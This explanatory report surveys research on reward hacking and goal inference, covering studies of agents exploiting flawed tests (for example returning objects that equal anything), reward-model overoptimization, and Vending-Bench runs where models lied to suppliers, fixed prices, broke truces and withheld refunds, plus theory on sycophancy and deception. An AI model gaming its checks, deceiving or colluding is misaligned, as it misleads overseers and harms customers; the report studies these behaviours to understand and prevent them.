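*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this kind of problem that developers need to limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI, because they cannot locate the breaking point in advance. It also argues that severe failure is the plausible default under strong optimization. That claim is harder to support, because the lack of proof that the gap between proxy and objective is of a harmless kind doesn't show that it is harmful.

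### How exploitation grew with ability

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how ability affects the behavior of reinforcement-learning agents trained on flawed proxies for the true reward. They used four settings, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic, and varied the agents' ability by changing the size of their networks, the length of training and the precision with which they could observe or act. More capable agents tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

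Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly as networks got larger. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy measured the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway, but larger ones learned to block the entrance ramp, which kept the cars on the highway moving fast while others waited. Pan and colleagues called the point where such a strategy appears a capability threshold. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this strategy.

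Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton examined a more gradual failure in the same year. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Measuring the true quality of millions of answers would take too many human judges, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores and checked them with the large one.

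True quality rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern called overoptimization. One method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in true quality then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With larger reward models, quality improved more before it declined.

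The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A larger model gained less from optimization, but its quality did not start to fall any sooner. So a more able agent does not always exploit a proxy more. In the traffic task, greater ability made a new strategy possible, while Gao and colleagues mainly varied how hard they searched for high scores.

### Language models in a gridworld

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models hack rewards without any training on the task. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. In several puzzles, the agent observes a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted.

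In the puzzle Boat Race, the agent earns rewards for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back again. Its hidden score averaged 12.7, compared with 48.4 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which completed laps. GPT-5-mini also earned less observed reward, averaging 9.4 compared with Qwen3's 24.1, so moving back and forth looks more like a poor plan than a clever exploit.

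The prompts did not mention the goal, which could explain some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told the ordinary version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still less than half of what the reasoning version scored without that instruction. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 21.2 with more reasoning effort.

An agent can also score well by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether agents avoid an off switch, Qwen3 scored well because it mistook the switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

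The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. Before training, the models did so badly that there was no gap between the two scores. After training on Boat Race, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about zero. They had found the loop and learned to repeat it efficiently. Qwen3 earned only about 24 by completing laps, so switching to laps would have raised their observed reward only slightly.

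In another puzzle, taking a forbidden shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden score in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The more capable model scored higher on both measures, but the gap between them remained about 15. Prompts that encouraged exploration only made the models settle on the shortcut later.

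### Learning where the tests are weak

An agent can find an exploit by chance or understand how it works. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter coding model as it learned to exploit flaws in its reward. They rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of software tests with three known weaknesses. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer.

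The model's proxy score rose to 0.86, where 1 means passing every test. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100, then fell to 0.12, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

During training, the researchers asked the model whether each program in a fixed collection solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other models graded the answers. The model began to judge correctness around step 27, to predict test results around step 47, and to explain the tests' weaknesses around step 103. Sustained hacking began only around step 164.

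This order gives developers some warning. Some saved copies of the model hacked less than 5 per cent of the time. Twenty steps later, those that had scored high on all three questions hacked 37 per cent of the time, while those that had scored low hacked 5 per cent. At step 40, the model defended 82 per cent of the hacked programs in the collection as correct, but by step 200 it acknowledged that 74 per cent of them did not solve the problem.

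Rewarding only correct programs reduced hacking from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 steps, but the model could still explain the weaknesses just as well. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps instead of 164. Closing two of the three loopholes moved the hacking to the third. Repairing a test after hacking has begun therefore changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove what it has learned.

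### A year with a vending machine

The coding tests had weaknesses that the researchers knew about in advance. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a business and can invent its own ways to exploit the measure of success.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent a vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Each job was easy, but most runs took about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens and any notes it looked up.

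Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But it sold nothing in one run, and every model had runs that went wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales meant failure, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee. Failures did not cluster around the time the context window filled, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that limited memory caused them.

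A second version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and scores the agent only by its final bank balance. In the Arena variant, several agents compete at the same location. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, so an agent that cheats is arguably following them. The balance is still a flawed measure of success, since few owners would want a manager to increase it by fraud.

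By early 2026, agents could keep the business going and had begun to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and formed a price cartel in Arena, as Futurism reported. Claude World, an unofficial site, adds that the model told a supplier it bought "exclusively from you" when it also bought from others, and got a 40 per cent discount. The model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes for the year.

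Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, behaved better and earned much less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often, but found no case of the deception or power-seeking seen in earlier models. Its lower profits seem to be due mostly to poor management rather than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its vending machine nearly empty.

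Too much reasoning may have contributed. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the next setting down, which led to more than twice as many compactions. It earned much more at the lower setting, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suggests that less frequent compaction at the lower setting let it retain information for longer.

Opus 4.8's better behaviour may not have come from better values. When it declined to cheat, its reasoning usually mentioned possible penalties, whereas the reasoning of older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often mentioned ethics.

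Claude Fable 5 misbehaved more and earned little. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and, across five Arena runs, was the only agent to propose price-fixing. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It finished behind both competitors.

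Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors in the Arena tests of July 2026, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 also invented competing offers to get better prices from suppliers. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while Sol refunded $655 and still won.

Sol was also dishonest with its competitors. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the tests, describes how Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a simulated management, but it always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

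The table shows the average balances of agents that ran a vending machine alone, and describes how agents behaved in both versions of the test. The figures come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 | Some price-fixing |
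| Claude Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Deception and price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented offers, broken truces, unpaid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Fake price histories, no collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, no collusion |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for, no collusion |

Misconduct and earnings do not rise together in this list. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the list how much a given lie earned. A better test would be to run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest. It also seems possible to make a large profit honestly, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year.

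Many of these agents suspected that they were in a simulation, which makes it hard to predict how they would treat real customers. Suspicion can also reduce profits. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later test, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the original Vending-Bench paper and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. The model placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

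### Too hard, or just more work

An agent may hack because it cannot do the real task, or because hacking takes less effort. More ability or a larger budget might stop an agent that hacks for the first reason, but may not stop one that hacks for the second, because it could already do the task properly.

Suppose passing a test is worth 1 to an agent. An honest solution passes 95 per cent of the time and requires effort that subtracts 0.3, for a net value of 0.65. A hack passes 90 per cent of the time and requires effort that subtracts 0.05, for a net value of 0.85. An agent that cares only about passing and effort will hack, even though it could almost always solve the problem honestly. To find out whether an agent hacks to save effort or because it can't solve the problems, a researcher can close the loophole and see whether it solves the same problems honestly.

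Opus 5's unpaid refunds are a clear case of hacking to save effort. Paying a refund takes no special skill, and in one run the model reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens and carry no clear penalty.

The model Beigi and colleagues trained seems to have hacked for both reasons. Its score on the complete tests fell from 0.49 to 0.12 as hacking spread, so it had stopped solving many problems it could solve before. When the researchers rewarded only correct programs, the share of fully honest solutions climbed back toward 0.49. The problems it still didn't solve may have been too hard for it. The reward did not penalize effort, so the model probably learned the hack because it worked on easy and hard problems alike.

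In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to hack software tests, then showed those models' programs to other agents as examples. They compared hard tasks with a full set of tasks, and counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a strict check.

After seeing ten programs by one of the hacking models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 per cent of its first attempts at new tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent. GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen coding model each did so in 0.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so it was probably unwilling to copy the trick. The small model may not have recognized the trick or been able to use it.

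Hu and colleagues then arranged agents in chains, each learning from programs by the one before it. While hacks are still rare, whether they spread depends on

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $k$ is the number of example programs, $\theta_1$ is the probability that an agent hacks when exactly one example is a hack, and $u_0$ is the probability that it solves the task when no example is a hack. Hacks spread if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and die out if it is below. Suppose an agent sees five examples and $\theta_1$ is 0.1. If it can solve 90 per cent of the tasks, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.56, because its honest solutions crowd out the hacks. If it can solve only 25 per cent, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2.

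The experiments followed this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks along the chain. On tasks that an agent solved alone at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains after the original hacker had left. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more at later links, and its programs contained increasingly persuasive comments justifying the hack.

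Failure can also prompt an agent to hack. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but in tasks where it failed and saw the test results, it went on to hack in 25 per cent after seeing ten examples. These were also the tasks it found hardest, so the figure does not separate the effect of failure from that of difficulty.

In another experiment, an agent combined programs by four coders, one of which was a trained hacker, into a final submission. Some agents often submitted a hack when only the hacker's program had passed the tests, but almost never when another coder's program had passed too.

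## Telling a limit from random error or a different goal

An agent that hacks a software test because it cannot solve the problem may submit the same program as one that hacks the test to save effort. Other failures are also ambiguous. A courier who delivers a parcel late may have run into traffic, planned her route badly or decided that the customer did not matter.

Traffic is the easiest explanation to rule out. Random traffic delays should affect different customers on different days, so if the same customer's parcel is late every week, the cause is probably something else.

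### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Statisticians make this comparison with numbers. Suppose an agent attempts the same task several times, and the right output is 0. The bias is the difference between its average output and the target. The variance is the average squared distance between its outputs and their own average. The error is the average squared distance from the target, and it splits exactly into two parts:

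$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts and not from a constant bias.

| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| −3, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
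| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 9 | 2.67 | 11.67 | 0.23 |

The agent in the top row makes the same mistake every time. The agent in the middle row is right on average but unreliable, and has the highest error incoherence and the smallest error. The agent in the bottom row always aims too high, by varying amounts. If its squared bias fell to 0.01 and its variance to 0.1, its error would almost vanish, but its error incoherence would rise to 0.91.

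### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured error incoherence in language models to find out whether the models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" that pursues no goal in particular.

The idea came from a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study. A few volunteers listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Others ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains each one's behaviour. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. The survey measured the impressions of only 15 people. People may also find a clever agent's goals harder to identify, and mistake that for a lack of goals.

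The 2026 study used repeated attempts instead of impressions. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), repaired software in SWE-bench, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being shut down. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. On the science and knowledge questions, the example questions in the prompt also varied between attempts.

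For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its error on that test is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is $p$. Across many tests, error incoherence is roughly the chance that the model would pass on another attempt at a test where it failed, with the failure picked at random.

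The clearest result was that error incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. In the software tasks, it rose with the number of actions. In an extreme case, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models also tended to become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

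Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface by taking small steps downhill. After training, each network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended nearer the bottom, and as network size increased, bias shrank faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

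### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that error incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, or perfectly coherent. A model that is almost always right can score close to 1 because its few errors are scattered. On a single software test, a model that improves from passing 10 per cent of the time to 90 per cent becomes more "incoherent" by definition.

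Systematic deviations can also show up as variance. In the earlier anchoring example, the right answer was 100, but the agent answered 80 or 120 depending on its anchor. If the anchor varies between attempts, those answers have no bias and an error incoherence of 1, although anyone who knows the anchor can predict each error. In the bowl experiment, too, the variance came from differences between starting points rather than from chance, because the networks always took the step they rated most probable and so followed the same path every time from a given starting point.

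Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error incoherence". In their revised blog post, they explain that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and they call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent".

Another objection is that a constant error may come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal. The study links bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but the smallest networks in the bowl experiment stalled before reaching the bottom because they could no longer follow the right path, not because they had a different target. Similarly, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time, even if it has no goal of misleading anyone.

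In reply, one author argued that an agent with a hidden aim would consistently produce an outcome its designers did not want, which would appear as bias. Failures that are mostly variance would therefore be evidence against a hidden aim. Bias does not prove a hidden aim, however, because it has many other causes. The argument also applies only to tests where the hidden aim would change the result. An agent that wants more computing power, for example, has no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. And an agent that sabotaged software differently each time would break different tests, so much of the damage would count as variance.

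Models reason for longer on harder questions, which complicates the result about length. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

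This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. Some questions may have one obvious wrong answer that a model can reach quickly and several others that it can justify only at length. Or a model may by chance start an attempt badly, become uncertain, and then both write more and give a less predictable answer. The study's experiment with reasoning budgets suggests that length is not the cause. When the researchers raised the budget, error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget lets a model catch more of its own mistakes.

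Averaging attempts also reduced incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias remained. Averaging works better for answers than for actions, because an agent that has already deleted a file cannot average that action with other attempts.

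The paper still concludes that advanced AI will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The research dates from the summer of 2025, and most of the tasks had a known right answer and were unlikely to lead a model to aim for a wrong one. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate if the training objective is badly specified.

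### One behaviour, many goals

Even when repeated attempts have ruled out chance, the same choices can fit either a different goal or bad planning. Suppose a courier can choose among three routes, on which 12, 16 or 20 parcels would arrive on time, and she always takes the route with 12. She may be an excellent planner who wants parcels to be late. Or she may want them to be on time but plan so badly that she always picks the worst route, perhaps because she reads her ranking of the routes upside down.

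Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which is what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. They define the opposite of a planner by

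$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

Suppose $R$ counts parcels delivered on time and $p$ is a perfect planner. The courier who wants late parcels has the policy $p(-R)$. This is the same as $(-p)(R)$, the policy of the courier who wants parcels on time but mistakenly picks the option she ranks lowest. Watching them in more situations would not help tell them apart, because they would act the same way in every one.

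When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the two explanations of the courier's behavior are about equally simple, because they differ by little more than a couple of minus signs.

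Some absurd explanations of an agent's behavior are simpler than the sensible one. One is that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly. Another is that it wants nothing and just follows its policy. A program for either needs only the policy and a few more lines. Any correct explanation must also reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to separate what the person wants from every bias in how they pursue it. For instance, it would specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and for wine.

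The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. That the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, supported in the paper by informal arguments. Even without this conjecture, simplicity does not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

People still routinely judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions because people cannot derive them from observation alone.

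Looking inside the agent can help. In one of the paper's examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If her decision procedure were a program, a reader could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether it calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the reader would have to know what each part of the program represents. A variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else, and neurons have no labels.

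### Inferring goals and limits together

Researchers can make progress by assuming something about how an agent plans. The usual assumption is that it makes random mistakes, with expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta\,R(a)}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the true value of action $a$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This model treats every departure from the best action as random error, so a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day would appear to want to smoke.

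*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added two kinds of systematic deviation. Its agents could have false beliefs, and they could discount the future hyperbolically, which has much the same effect as present bias. In a simple version, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. An agent then prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, which it values at \$55. But it prefers \$110 in 31 days (valued at \$3.44) to \$100 in 30 days (valued at \$3.23), and once the 30 days have passed, it will switch to preferring the \$100.

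In one example, a woman takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She could have reached another branch sooner by a different path, and should have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts from the start. A likely explanation is that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation, but she may instead not have known that the other branch was open. The computer program calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases is.

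When an agent chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on one, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random mistakes concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts. Among 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. People were close to evenly divided, so their answers are a weak test of the first program. Their answers can also show only whether the program shares human assumptions, not whether those assumptions are right.

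Evans and colleagues had to specify in advance which biases were possible and how probable each one was. If a bias missing from the list caused the agent's behavior, the program would have to attribute the behavior to a listed bias, to noise or to the agent's preferences.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation an agent uses. Suppose an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when the way there is easy to find, but to a blue star when the way to the orange one would take a long search to find. If the paths to the orange star are equally long in both cases, a model with only random mistakes cannot explain the switch. A model with limited search can explain it, because an agent that prefers the orange star will still miss it if it does not look far enough ahead.

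Their method assumes that the agent uses a known search procedure that it can stop at any point. The method finds the goal and stopping point that together best explain the agent's choices. The researchers tested it on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes. It recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of new moves, compared with 20 per cent for a model that treats mistakes as random. The conditions were ideal for the method, because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure it assumes.

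The predictions improved much less with real people. The method correctly predicted 44.2 per cent of moves in human chess games, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best rival method. But the inferred amounts of search made sense, since they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the weakest players seemed to use the colour's literal name, while stronger players sometimes worked out how their partner would interpret a description.

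Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so they did not have to infer the players' goals. A player who was deliberately losing to a child would look like someone who searches very little.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that an observer can more easily learn how a person weighs two kinds of mistake when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, every doctor will treat a patient who is certainly ill, so an observer learns little about a doctor's priorities from that choice. A doctor who starts treatment when the chance of illness reaches 20 per cent must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, an observer can identify such preferences exactly from uncertain decisions even when the person does not decide optimally.

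### Adding resources to see what changes

An experimenter who controls the agent can give it more time, memory or lookahead and measure whether the deviation shrinks, stays the same or grows.

The earlier agent chooses between two options by imagining how things might turn out, and each mental sample points to the better option with probability 0.7. A second agent draws the same samples but wants the worse option. A third always takes the option listed first, which is the better one half the time. The table shows how often each fails to choose the better option.

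| Samples | Wants the better option | Wants the worse option | Takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 92.2% | 50.0% |

If a deviation shrinks when the agent gets more of a resource, it suggests a limit, whereas growth suggests a different goal. A deviation that stays the same suggests a habit or something else that the resource does not affect. In the results described earlier, models solved far more logic puzzles when they could reason at length, and an agent that had lost a rule in compaction obeyed it again once the rule was back in its summary. The simulated bird with a substitute goal, by contrast, would have kept making its rounds even with perfect sight and unlimited planning.

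Each result can mislead. A deviation caused by a limit may stay the same because the experimenter added the wrong resource, such as more planning for the bird that could not see distant worms. The agent may also fail to use the added resource, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 left most of its reasoning budget unused. Or the increase may be too small. For example, a chess program that looks two moves further ahead may still throw away its pawns.

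A deviation can also grow without the agent having a different goal. For example, an agent with little data may do worse when it plans further ahead. In the traffic simulation, larger networks blocked the entrance ramp because the written reward was flawed, so the growing harm did not show that they had acquired another goal.

A deviation that shrinks with more reasoning is the most reassuring result, so it is the most important to check. An agent with a different goal may use the extra reasoning to work out that someone is testing it, then behave well until the test is over. Its scores would look the same as those of an honest agent that needed more time. A safer design compares how the agent behaves when it has reason to think its choice matters to its own goal with how it behaves when it has no such reason.

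The test must also assume that agents use extra resources to get more of what they want. The courier who reads her ranking upside down would do worse with more time, because a more accurate ranking would lead her more reliably to the worst route. Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning implies that no number of extra trials could distinguish her from a courier who wants late parcels. The assumption is reasonable for most agents, but not all. For instance, the planner with present bias who foresaw her own weakness ended up with a smaller treat than the one who didn't foresee it.

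Giving an agent a specific piece of information often reveals more about why it deviates than giving it more resources in general. In the grid experiment, the model sometimes picked up a key although there was no door to open. An experimenter could tell it that the grid has no doors. If it then stopped collecting keys, it had probably been applying a rule that keys are usually useful. If it continued, even on runs where it correctly stated that the key had no use, it would become more likely that the model was attracted to keys themselves.

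### Wrong models that confirm themselves

Some limits remain however long an agent thinks. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that reason correctly from a model of the world that cannot represent the truth. Their behaviour determines what they observe, so their observations can seem to confirm the wrong model.

Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent can either agree or give an honest correction, and it wants approval. Its model of the world has a single number, $\theta$. It believes that users approve of agreement with probability $\theta$ and of honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot conceive that they might like both. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of its answers, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

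$$\theta^{*} = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_H$ are the true probabilities of approval for agreement and honesty. The agent prefers to agree whenever $\theta^{*}$ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, sets $\theta$ to 0.6 and infers that users would approve of honesty only 40 per cent of the time, so it continues to agree. Being honest in a tenth of its answers would not correct the mistake, because $\theta^{*}$ would still be 0.55. An agent that starts out honest sees 90 per cent approval and stays honest. An agent with a separate approval estimate for each kind of answer would learn that honesty wins more approval.

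Rewarding honesty more than agreement is therefore not enough to guarantee that this agent will be honest. The designer must also make sure that agreement wins approval less than half the time. If both kinds of answer win approval less than half the time, the agent can switch back and forth, because whichever one it has been giving looks worse.

More time to think would not help the sycophantic agent, because it already draws the right conclusion from its model. An experimenter could easily mistake it for an agent that values agreement for its own sake, but can tell the two apart by forcing the agent to answer honestly for a while. Once the sycophantic agent has agreed in less than 80 per cent of its answers overall, $\theta^{*}$ falls below 0.5 and it stays honest by choice. An agent that valued agreement for its own sake would go back to agreeing when the experimenter stopped forcing it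 to be honest.

Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to deception. Say that honesty is worth 5 to an agent, successful deception 10 and getting caught −10. Deception is then worth more than honesty if the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent. The true chance is 40 per cent, so deception is worth 2 on average. But the agent cannot represent any chance above 20 per cent. However often it gets caught, it settles on an estimate of 20 per cent, values deception at 6 and continues to deceive.

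Under the paper's own formula, a larger penalty could prevent such deception, although the paper attributes it to the agent's beliefs and not to the size of the penalty. If getting caught were worth −20 and the agent knew it, the agent would choose honesty, because deception would be worth only 4 to it even at its estimated 20 per cent chance of getting caught. Catching the agent more often would not change its choice, because it cannot represent the higher risk.

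The proofs do not show that language models have such rigid beliefs. A large network can represent approval of honesty and approval of agreement separately, and training usually exposes it to examples of both. Xu and colleagues report that when they varied the rewards, six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts. This supports the theory as a description of the models' behaviour, but other combinations of beliefs and goals could produce the same choices.

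## The argument that limits make agents safer

An agent cannot exploit a loophole that it is too limited to find. In the traffic simulation, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the entrance ramp. Some researchers conclude that developers should limit agents on purpose. Their argument has four premises:

1. The objective that a designer gives an agent is always somewhat wrong.
2. An agent needs competence to do serious harm in pursuit of a wrong objective.
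3. Limits reduce an agent's harmful competence more than its useful competence.
4. Developers can keep the limits in place.

Earlier results support the claim that objectives are always somewhat wrong. For example, Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable if an agent can randomize freely. But many flawed objectives do little damage even when a capable agent pursues them, so the argument depends on objectives whose flaws lead such an agent to disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which nearly all objectives have flaws this serious.

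### Acting blindly and optimizing blindly

In their model, a true reward function gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy for it, learns how its environment works, and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. A designer can use such a proxy to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to choose any method.

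Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One, the contemporary value, is the best expected result of a plan made without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, so the world stays roughly as it was.

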